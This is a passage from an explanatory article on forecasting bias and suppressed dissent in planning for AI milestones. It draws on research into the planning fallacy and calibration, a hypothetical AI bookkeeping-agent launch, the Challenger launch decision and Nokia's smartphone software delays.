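# Forecasting bias and suppressed dissent in planning for AI capability milestones

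## Forecasts, targets and how organisations get them wrong

Organisations that develop artificial intelligence plan around capability milestones, which specify what an AI system should be able to do by a given date, such as driving across a city with nobody at the wheel by the end of next year. Budgets, hiring, orders for computer chips, marketing and safety testing all depend on these dates, which are often wrong. Companies have repeatedly shipped AI products later than they promised, while many outside experts expected AI in general to improve more slowly than it did. Some of these errors come from honest overconfidence. In other cases, somebody inside the organisation knew better but kept quiet, or spoke up and lost the argument. Researchers have studied such errors since well before modern AI, mostly in railways, tunnels, software and student essays, and much of the vocabulary for describing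 them comes from that work.

### One date, several meanings

In an invented example, a company has a team of forty people building an AI agent that does a small firm's monthly bookkeeping. The launch date is 1 September, and the milestone is that by then the agent can close a month's accounts with fewer than one wrong entry in a thousand.

The team lead's forecast is an even chance that the agent will be ready by mid-November and a 90% chance that it will be ready by the end of February. The September date is a target, a date the organisation aims at, which need not be the one anybody thinks most likely. The chief executive picked it because a big accounting trade fair opens that week. In May the company tells customers that they will have the agent in September, and some of them give notice to their bookkeepers. The date is now also a public commitment, and missing it costs other people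 money.

A company can sensibly set a target of September, forecast November and commit to the following March. Problems start when it uses one date for all three. McConnell (2006), in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, observed that executives who ask for an "estimate" are often asking for a commitment, or for a plan to meet a target. An engineer who interprets the question that way will answer "September" without having forecast anything. Lecture slides by Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2019) include a cynical definition of the resulting estimate as the most optimistic date that has any chance of being met. In O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Software Estimation Tips*, McConnell recommends asking whether a single date is an estimate or really a target, and then how probable it is.

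Planners can also confuse capability forecasts with delivery forecasts. A capability forecast predicts what AI systems in general will be able to do and when, for example that some system will keep books at that error rate by December. A delivery forecast predicts when a particular organisation will finish or ship a particular product. Both can be wrong, in opposite directions. A rival laboratory's model might reach the error rate in June, months before anyone expected it, while the team's own product slips to the following spring because a privacy review drags on and the chips arrive late. The slip is poor evidence that AI is advancing slowly, and the rival's result doesn't give much reason to expect the team to ship on time.

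A capacity assessment estimates whether a plan can work at all, given the available staff, equipment, computing power, testing time and technical maturity. One of the team's test engineers makes such an assessment in June and finds that checking the error rate across enough kinds of business takes six weeks, while the schedule allows two.

### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the classic explanation for why experienced people would believe in the September date. It means underestimating how long one's own task will take while knowing that similar tasks ran late. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US defence research agency that became a journal article in 1979. They noted that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take even when they have a long record of missing their own schedules.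 Unlike a beginner who guesses too low out of ignorance, someone who commits the planning fallacy has the relevant information and does not use it.

Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to the kind of evidence that planners use. People tend to take the inside view, in which they work from the details of the case in front of them, listing the steps, imagining doing them and adding up the time. The outside view starts from how long comparable past projects, the reference class, usually took. The inside view goes wrong partly because small risks compound. Suppose that the bookkeeping launch needs ten independent things to go right, among them the data licence, the training run and the auditor's approval, and that each has a 95% chance. The chance that all ten go right is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. At 90% each, it falls to about 35%. A planner who inspects the risks one at a time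 finds each of them unlikely and sees no reason to move the date. Kahneman and Tversky argued that adding some slack rarely helps enough, because the padded date stays too close to the original one.

Their evidence on schedules was thin, consisting of common observation and a study of engineers who estimated repair times at power stations. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) collected better data for *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and asked each to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit it. They also asked for a date "if everything went as well as it possibly could" and another if everything went as poorly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when the theses came in.

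The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by their best-guess date, and only 48.7% by their worst-case date, which averaged 48.6 days. The 55.5-day average is an underestimate because it excludes four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. Students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77, so the guesses helped identify who would be slow even though most were too early.

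Buehler and colleagues tested whether the students were only telling the interviewer what sounded good. They asked 104 other students to predict when they would finish tasks planned for the coming week, and told some of them that the whole purpose was to compare predictions with results. Telling them this made no difference. For school projects, the average prediction across both groups was 5.8 days and the average result was 10.7 days.

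In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for getting the work done, 7% concerned past experience and 3% concerned possible obstacles. They attributed an earlier late project of their own to more temporary and more specific causes than they gave for a friend's lateness. Someone who explains every past delay this way has no reason to count those delays against the present plan.

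Remembering past work was not enough to correct this. In a fourth study, 123 students had to complete an hour-long computer tutorial, and the computer secretly logged when they finished. Of those who predicted without any prompting, 29.3% finished on time. Among those who first recalled past assignments, 38.1% did, a difference too small to rule out chance. Another group also had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and to describe how that might happen. On average they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% finished on time. But the typical error stayed at just under two days, early or late. The exercise removed the tendency to finish later than predicted but did not make individual predictions more accurate. It would therefore help a planner mainly worried about lateness more than a company that has booked a trade-fair stand for a particular week.

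Outsiders are biased too, but towards overestimating how long a task will take. Participants in the tutorial study predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, while other students predicted that they would take 8.5.

The tutorial study also offers some support for ambitious targets. The researchers assigned deadlines at random, and the shorter deadline led students to finish sooner. Those given one week took 4.3 days on average, against 9.1 for those given two. It is doubtful how far this carries over from an hour's exercise to forty engineers, but the September date could be decent management even if it is a bad forecast.

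Companies, like students, underestimate what their projects will take. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, of 44 pioneering chemical plants owned by firms such as 3M and DuPont. The plants cost more than twice their initial estimates, and a year after start-up about half of them still produced less than 75% of their designed output. These were experienced companies working with unfamiliar technology, which makes them a closer match for an AI laboratory than a student writing a thesis.

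### Calibration

Forecasters who give probabilities, rather than only dates, can be checked for calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the team's lead says "80%" about a hundred deadlines, the team should meet about eighty of them. The students in the Waterloo studies said how certain they were, so their calibration is easy to compute. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, reports a similar test in which finance chiefs of large American companies gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the next year's stock-market return.

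| Forecast | Average or stated probability | How often it came true |
|---|---|---|
| Students finish a school project by their predicted time (Buehler and colleagues, second study) | 74.1% | 37.1% |
| Students finish an everyday task, such as fixing a bicycle, by their predicted time (same study) | 69.9% | 42.5% |
| Students finish a school project by their predicted time (third study) | 83.5% | 43.6% |
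| The stock-market return falls inside a finance chief's range (Flyvbjerg) | 80% | 33% |
| An unknown quantity falls inside the forecaster's range (Kahneman and Tversky) | 98% | typically under 75% |

Weather forecasters are the well-known exception. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which the next day's temperature fell outside meteorologists' ranges about as often as it should, and credit this to repetition and quick feedback. Planners at a company that launches two products a year get neither. A single launch also can't show whether they are calibrated. If the team's lead gives a 90% chance that an agent will be ready by the end of February and it is ready in April, this may be the one time in ten that such a forecast should miss.

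Telling people that they are overconfident does little. Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, reviewed 65 articles on bias among software developers and noted that warnings about a bias, and even personal feedback, rarely work. Changing the task tends to be more promising.

### Optimism or misrepresentation

The students gained little by naming an early thesis date, but someone at the bookkeeping company might benefit from an early forecast. A team lead might say "September" because saying "February" could mean losing the forty engineers to another project. If the forecast is wrong, the cause could be optimism bias or strategic misrepresentation. Optimism bias is an unintended tendency to expect better outcomes than the record supports. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately giving a rosier forecast than one believes, to win approval,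 money or customers. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies very large projects, calls both deception in his *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), with optimism bias as self-deception. The two need different remedies, because better data may help an optimist but not someone who already has the data and is misrepresenting the date.

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, made the best-known case that low cost estimates come from deceit. In their sample of transport projects, planners had underestimated the cost nine times out of ten, and the estimates had not improved in seventy years. They argued that honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates, and should shrink as a profession gains experience. They doubted that a whole profession could stay innocently optimistic for so long.

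Kahneman and Dan Lovallo replied in 2003 that experts cannot be counted on to learn from their own mistakes or other people's. The Waterloo studies give some support to that reply, because people who blame every delay on bad luck can keep making honest errors for decades. Flyvbjerg objects that most such experiments used students in simple laboratory settings. The theses in the Waterloo studies were real, but nobody's funding depended on the predicted date. After long discussions with Kahneman, Flyvbjerg concluded that both honest error and deliberate misrepresentation play a part, and that the share of misrepresentation grows as the stakes and political pressure rise.

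Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that choosing the best-looking proposals leads to disappointment even when the forecasts are unbiased. For example, five teams might each propose a project that would actually take 12 months. Their estimates are 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 months, which are right on average. If the company funds the two projects with the shortest estimates, they finish four and two months late.

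Even if the predicted payoff Y matches the real payoff X on average across all proposals, Y can exceed X on average among those that get chosen, and the gap grows as selection gets stricter. One-sided errors therefore don't by themselves show that planners lied. Selection could also make the errors persist for seventy years, since organisations keep picking the proposals that look best. Eliasson and Fosgerau still say there is substantial evidence that planners sometimes deceive.

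So a missed date alone doesn't show why the forecast was wrong. The best evidence is what the same people privately expected when they gave the public figure. If the bookkeeping company's finance department budgets for no revenue before March while the website says September, optimism is a poor explanation. Something like this happened with the Sydney Opera House, which cost about fifteen times its published budget. The architect's son, quoted by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, said that the published figure was an eighth of the real budget and that politicians had chosen it to win approval. He had his father's reputation to defend, so it would be better to have the documents as well.

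Without a second number to check a forecast against, one can compare forecasters who do similar work under different incentives. In the countries that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, rail projects typically compete with one another for grants, while road funding tends to come as a block. A survey of the causes of inaccurate traffic forecasts in 234 rail and road projects listed "deliberately slanted forecasts" as a main cause for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. The comparison is imperfect because road projects are more common, so their planners get more practice.

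Computer-game companies release many titles and learn quickly whether they met each date, so honest errors should fade with practice. Yet they keep announcing dates that they miss, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues read as a tactic to hold off competitors' sales. By contrast, small business owners mostly risk their own money and so have little reason to fool anyone else, but a third of them still rate their success as certain when more than 80% of such ventures fail.

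Forecasters rarely admit to distorting forecasts, but in the 1980s some American transport planners told the planning scholar Martin Wachs that they had to "cook" theirs to satisfy their superiors. Wachs acknowledged that the sample was small and most of the evidence circumstantial.

### Where a warning gets lost

The test engineer in the bookkeeping team now knows that the launch needs six weeks of testing and that the schedule allows only two. The chief executive, three levels up, could move the date.

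An engineer with bad news may say nothing. This reluctance to pass bad news up to decision-makers is called the mum effect, and it does not require cowardice. The engineer may assume that the managers already know, or that somebody else's component will be late first and the problem will go away. In an interview for a study by Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi, a British transport planner said "You know that the budget is too low", but that it is hard to tell the politicians, who know that high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

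If the engineer does speak up, the warning can weaken as it passes through management. "We cannot test this by September" becomes "testing is tight" in the manager's weekly note, and then a yellow square on a slide for the executives. Each person has softened it a little without quite lying. Wachs's planners went further. One had repeatedly lowered a project's cost figures and raised its passenger figures to please a local elected official, so the numbers the official received contained no warning.

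Decision-makers may also receive the warning intact and carry on regardless, which is called the deaf effect. Overruling a warning is not always an example of this. A chief executive who only repeats the September deadline has not answered the engineer's point. But one who knows that a rival is about to launch may decide to release the agent to fifty customers with a human checking every entry, which does answer it.

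Flyvbjerg lists several things that make organisations more likely to ignore objections. Money already spent makes it harder to stop a project. Power seems to matter too. In one experiment, people whom the researchers had made to feel powerful underestimated how long a task would take by more than others did. In his own fieldwork, Flyvbjerg found that when much was at stake, powerful people deliberately kept experts out of meetings so that they couldn't object.

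Finally, the organisation may punish the engineer who spoke up. The engineer gets a bad review, moves to a duller project, or leaves. The September decision has already been made by then, but the company loses the next warning because colleagues who saw what happened will be less willing to speak up. The documented cases probably make silence look rarer than it is, because a warning that nobody voiced usually leaves no trace, while a punished one tends to leave evidence such as emails, a lawsuit or a newspaper interview.

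### Judging a case once the ending is known

People investigate failures, but they rarely investigate a product that shipped on time over an engineer's objections and worked. Suppose staff at the bookkeeping company raised thirty serious warnings in three years, managers overruled all of them, and four came true. A historian who studies only those four will find that managers ignored good advice every time. The historian would have to study all thirty to tell whether the managers had reasonable judgement, the engineers warned about everything, or the company was lucky.

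In successful projects, leaders can also be more realistic than their technical staff. When NASA's engineers estimated the cost of the Apollo moon programme at $10 billion, the agency's leaders told them they were wrong to assume everything would work. The engineers raised their estimate to $13 billion, and the leaders then asked Congress for $20 billion. Flyvbjerg credits that margin with making Apollo a rare giant project that came in on budget. A study of disasters alone would be unlikely to find this pattern.

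Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a warning. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as having been predictable at the time. In the 1920s Geoffrey Faber invested his own, his mother's and some friends' money in a new publishing house, sure that everyone would profit. A year later, close to bankruptcy, he wrote in his diary that he ought to have foreseen trouble. If the firm had failed, anyone who had advised him against the venture would seem wise, but because it survived as Faber & Faber, the same advice would now seem timid.

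The best protection is a document written before the outcome is known. A note from June in which the test engineer recorded the six weeks and a probability of failure is much stronger evidence than what the same engineer tells a journalist from memory in December.

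## The space shuttle programme before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Few failures have left behind as many dated documents. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, which took sworn testimony and collected memos going back to the 1970s. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes both a flight schedule that NASA, the American space agency, could not have kept and the decision to launch on a very cold morning. People still disagree about how far the schedule led to that decision.

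### Twenty-four flights a year

NASA had promoted the shuttle as a way to make space flight routine and economical, and the savings depended on flying often. An early plan was for one mission a week. NASA cut that figure several times, and in 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986.

Crews did most of their training in two simulators, which could prepare them for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Both were out of date and needed constant attention to support even that many flights, and NASA had spread its small budget for improving them over ten years. The 1990 schedule required at least 1.6 times as much training as the simulators could provide.

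Spare parts were also short. NASA had planned to stock enough for 12 flights a year by the spring of 1986. Deliveries kept close to plan until early 1985 and then fell behind, and a year later NASA had 32,000 of the 50,000 items it needed. In October 1985, managers in Houston estimated the orbiters' logistics needs at $285.3 million, but budget cuts then removed $83.3 million of that. Deferring $11.2 million of purchases in 1986 would have cost $32.8 million over the following two years. Technicians coped by taking parts from one orbiter to fit another, as they did for 45 of the roughly 300 parts Challenger needed before its last flight. By the spring of 1986, every orbiter would have been in use, leaving none to take parts from.

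Late changes to crews and cargo used up much of the remaining capacity. More than 20% of the major changes came in the last five months before a launch, when they were most disruptive. After NASA made a late addition to one crew, the congressman Bill Nelson, it had to move another passenger and his experiments to Challenger three months before the shuttle flew, and remove two other experiments. Crew training came last in the preparations, so delays in earlier steps cut into it. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield said the crews of two later flights would have had to average 31 and 33 hours in the simulator to complete their required training, which he called "ridiculous".

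Hartsfield was speaking after the accident about flights that never took place, so hindsight may have strengthened his view. The stock counts and the budget cut are better evidence because they predate the accident. Leonard Nicholson, who managed shuttle integration in Houston, said his staff had also complained repeatedly at the time about late changes, but that their argument was "qualitative" and the political advantages of making the changes outweighed it. NASA had no tool to work out how a change to one flight would affect the others. Nicholson wanted one, but thought everyone was too busy to put it in place.

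The Rogers Commission concluded that the flight rate did not reflect the programme's capabilities and resources. NASA had therefore published its target of 24 flights a year without adequately assessing its capacity to meet it. It is less clear whether NASA's leaders believed the figure. They had a motive to exaggerate, since more flights made the shuttle look cheaper, but the Commission produced no lower forecast that they had kept private. The Commission put more weight on NASA's "can-do" attitude. In 1984 the agency had retrieved two stranded satellites within ten months of conceiving the mission, and such a success makes it easy to believe that staff will meet the next demand too.

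### The night of 27 January

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint to hold in the burning gas. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rings had to seal the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber seals more slowly. In bench tests in 1985, the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, found that a ring at 100°F (38°C) stayed in contact with the moving metal. At 75°F the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped.

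On the afternoon before the launch, a manager from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, asked whether Thiokol had any concerns about the cold forecast for the next morning. Engineers at the company's plant in Utah were seriously concerned. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, told them to work out a recommended launch temperature and to involve Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering. McDonald wanted the decision to be an engineering one, not a management one.

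In a first call at 5.45 p.m., Thiokol's staff said that the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, took this as a recommendation to delay and wanted to alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme from Houston. But Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

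The main teleconference began at 8.45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described the coldest flight so far, in January 1985, when the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had got past the first ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it jet black. Somebody pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also come back with soot behind a ring. When asked to quantify the danger, Boisjoly said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get the data since October. Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

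George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the advice of the contractor, Thiokol, but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, argued that the data did not change the case for flying. He objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that under such a rule the shuttle might not fly until April. He later said he might have used some of those words about April, but didn't believe they had gone out over the phone line.

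Thiokol asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, began by saying they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but each stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading them. The managers pointed to tests in which a ring still sealed after technicians had cut large pieces out of it. They took this to mean that the first ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then agreed to recommend launching, without polling the engineers.

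Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not prove it.

At about 11 p.m. Thiokol's booster manager read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly had already objected and been overruled, and he accepted that managers may hear an engineer out and then decide, so his silence may not be an example of the mum effect, although it looks like one. McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers beside him in Florida. He could see why they disputed the 53°F limit, but not why they would accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the motor's lowest rated temperature.

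The warning went no further than Marshall. Before midnight Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it had been settled, but Lucas was not in the chain of officials who approved a launch. Nobody told Aldrich or Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, and nobody told the launch director or the head of the launch centre. Mulloy said that the matter belonged at his own level, that it had been resolved, and that no launch rule had been broken. The launch director later testified, knowing the outcome, that he would have stopped the countdown if he had been told. The Rogers Commission also noted that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference.

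Aldrich did hear a different warning that morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that ice from the launch tower could damage the heat-shield tiles. The head of its shuttle division told colleagues in Florida to make sure NASA understood that it was not safe to launch. One of them told Aldrich's meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly", but a senior NASA engineer there did not take this as a no. The Commission judged Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and found that ice had not caused the accident. If the seals had held, probably nobody would have investigated Rockwell's objection, as happened with other overruled warnings.

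### One in a hundred, or one in a hundred thousand

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist and Commission member Richard Feynman compared the odds that people in the programme gave for losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, roughly 1 in 100. Managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000, which would mean that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

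The official responsible for safety at the launch range had taken an outside view, using the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew. A NASA document from 1985 stated that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or only that it ought to be, in which case NASA was using a target as a forecast.

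There was a similar spread of opinion about the liquid-fuel main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of the main engines causing a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman, counting only faults not yet discovered | no less than 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
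| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman made his own estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was 1 in 500 per engine per flight. He did not triple this for the three engines, because some failures would affect only one engine and the shuttle could abort a mission on the other two.

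The manufacturer's engineers in the table were far more confident than NASA's, so the estimates do not divide neatly between honest engineers and deluded managers. But the managers' figure was more than 300 times lower than that of the Marshall engineers who reported to them. Feynman did not decide whether the managers believed their figure or had produced it for outsiders. Some people at NASA distrusted such calculations altogether. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability: "Statistics don't count for anything".

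Officials also took comfort from the shuttle's record of 24 flights without a loss, but that record was weak evidence of safety. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe returns was 0.99^24, or 79%. An accident within 25 flights was much stronger evidence about the risk, because it had about a 22% chance of happening if the engineers were right and a 1 in 4,000 chance if the managers were.

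### The flights missing from the graph

Boisjoly could not quantify the effect of cold, but the records of earlier flights contained enough data to begin estimating it. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) analysed those records in an article. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the article's introduction with its two graphs.

The first graph shows only the seven flights that had come back with heat damage to the O-rings in the joints between segments. The coldest, at 53°F, had three damaged rings, the flights in the middle had one each, and the warmest, at 75°F, had two. The points form a rough U, and people on the teleconference concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. They had left out the flights without damage because they believed those flights would add no information. Cherry notes that if the 75-degree flight had had one damaged ring instead of two, the same graph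 might have led them to the right answer.

The second graph includes every flight. The Rogers Commission gave the counts, using O-ring temperatures calculated from the weather and other data:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

The link between temperature and damage is visible only when the undamaged flights are included. Of the seven damaged flights, four were cold and three were warm, but almost all the warm flights were undamaged. If temperature made no difference, and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the Commission drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the data. Anybody on the call could have made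 the table from existing records, but Thiokol's engineers and NASA's managers both missed the pattern.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also estimated the risk at launch. They used logistic regression, which assumes that log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt, where p is the probability of damage at temperature t, and finds the values of a and b that best fit the record. A negative b means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls, and the 23 flights they analysed gave strong evidence of this. Because damage did not always lead to catastrophic failure, they then estimated the chance that a joint would fail catastrophically. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature forecast for the launch. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced the estimate to about 2%.

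The 13% estimate is uncertain because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data, and nobody could check that the curve still held there. The air was actually 36°F when Challenger took off, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, according to extracts from the Commission's report in the Los Angeles Times (1986). Though rough, the 13% estimate is about 13,000 times the managers' figure for losing a shuttle from any cause. A 13% risk also means that Challenger's joints would probably have held, and the managers could then have cited a 25th success and a precedent for launching at a lower temperature.

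### Schedule pressure or habit

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, and against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly had warned in a July 1985 memo that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the seal problem soon. The Commission found no sign of pressure from outside NASA, and rejected a rumour that a link-up with the crew was planned during the president's State of the Union address.

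Pressure from the customer best explains why Lund changed sides in that half-hour. The managers had no new measurements and were only giving more weight to older tests, but they knew that Marshall disliked their answer. Lund said that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed, but Mason said that the reaction made little difference to him.

Schedule pressure is a less convincing explanation for NASA's conduct. NASA had called off a launch that day because of crosswinds. Marshall's staff had asked about the cold, and Hardy refused to overrule the contractor. One night's pressure also cannot explain why engineers and managers had let flights continue despite burnt O-rings since 1981.

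The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct behind the Challenger accident. In the archives, she found people who consistently followed NASA's own procedures, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Her paper *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) argues against treating NASA's managers as "amoral calculators" who weigh the benefits of breaking a rule against the penalty. She calls what went wrong the normalisation of deviance. An organisation sees something that its standards do not allow, finds a reason to accept it, and comes through unharmed. The next time, it treats the earlier case as the standard.

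The history of the seals fits this description. The designers had expected that hot gas would never touch the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight it burned away 0.053 inches of one. By the end of 1982 NASA had accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup and had reclassified the joint accordingly, but the flights continued. Engineers then calculated that the worst erosion to expect was 0.090 inches, and found in tests that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, a formal hold on flying until somebody resolved the problem or justified going ahead, and then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. In December a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, wrote to McDonald requesting that the problem be listed as closed, although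 it was not fixed, and McDonald put the request to NASA. Russell later told Rogers that he had written the request because he was asked to.

By then managers were describing the O-ring erosion as within a safety margin. Feynman countered that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

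Vaughan's account also helps to explain why Aldrich heard so little. The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never filed the reports that would have brought each case to Aldrich's office. Mulloy could think of the argument with Thiokol as a settled technical matter because it was settled by the standards his project had been using. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary of Vaughan's book, lists a further cause: units within NASA kept their knowledge to themselves.

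O-ring erosion had come to seem normal mainly to the people who signed the approvals. Engineers who had lived with it for years still objected to launching in the cold, and some people had never accepted the erosion at all. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote in 1977 that leaving the joint unchanged was "unacceptable". In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report on the slow progress of the repair work with the word "HELP!" Ebeling came to think that the company should stop shipping motors, but he admitted to the Rogers Commission that he had not said so to the right people.

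Habit explains why NASA kept flying with a seal it knew to be faulty and why Marshall found Thiokol's alarm so unreasonable, while the wish to satisfy a customer explains why Thiokol gave way. Vaughan does not deny that production pressure contributed. Her disagreement with the usual account matters most for the remedy, since the threat of punishment does little to deter people who do not think they are doing anything wrong. NASA's later history gives her some support. In 2003 foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing of the shuttle Columbia, which led to the deaths of its seven crew members, and the investigators' findings resembled those on Challenger.

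### A launch decision and a planning forecast

Thiokol's engineers had to judge whether launching the next morning was an acceptable risk, not predict when something would be ready, and waiting might have delayed the launch by only a few hours. A mistaken schedule is also usually easy to spot. Anyone could compare the nine flights in 1985 with a plan for 24, whereas a 1% risk of disaster can easily go unnoticed through two dozen flights. The flight-rate plan is therefore the closer parallel to a company's dates for an AI system. The teleconference is more useful as a record of how a warning fails. Nicholson's complaints about late changes and Boisjoly's about the cold both lost force because neither man had a number to support them, and in both cases the organisation had not made time to produce one.

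The schedule did affect safety in one way that did not depend on anyone giving in to pressure. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found more O-ring erosion, too late for the review.

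## Nokia's smartphone software and the reporting of bad news

In 2007 Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones. By 2010 its share had fallen to about a third, its software was well behind Apple's, and it had replaced its chief executive. Many Nokia managers who doubted the software schedules told their superiors that the work was going well, whereas Thiokol's engineers had told NASA that they objected before the Challenger launch.

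In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, management researchers Vuori and Huy (2016) reconstructed what happened at Nokia from 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They held the interviews between November 2012 and February 2014 and promised anonymity. They also had more than 200 informal conversations.

### A threat Nokia saw coming

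Nokia's leaders had good specifications for the iPhone about a year before Apple launched it in June 2007. An internal market review included a warning that Nokia had no touch screens in development, and the chief executive forwarded the message with the words "Please take action on this". A manager who worked close to him recalled that the touch screen came up at every meeting of the executive group. The executives therefore had a fairly good idea of what a rival would soon be able to do, but they were wrong about what Nokia could build and how soon.

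Nokia's answer to the iPhone depended mostly on software. Its smartphones ran on Symbian, an operating system that developers inside and outside the company found hard to work with. Nokia was developing a second system, MeeGo, to replace Symbian after several generations of phones. The company ran 40 to 50 phone projects a year, and the units running them kept asking for changes to Symbian to suit their own models. These changes piled up until the programmers could no longer maintain them all.

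### Two kinds of fear

Nokia's top managers were afraid of competitors and shareholders. One said his hair stood on end when he learned that the iPhone would use software Apple had been developing for its computers for decades. Another said that executives who missed their quarterly targets would soon lose their jobs. The managers knew that a new operating system would take years, but feared that admitting Symbian's weakness would hurt sales and morale. So they demanded touch-screen phones quickly while publicly saying that all was well. In November 2008 the chief executive said of Google's rival system Android, "Definitely, we are ahead".

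Nokia's own staff heard these statements too, and most middle managers were not very worried about Apple. Several thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the fast mobile connection of the time. They also compared competitors' existing phones with Nokia phones that were still in development.

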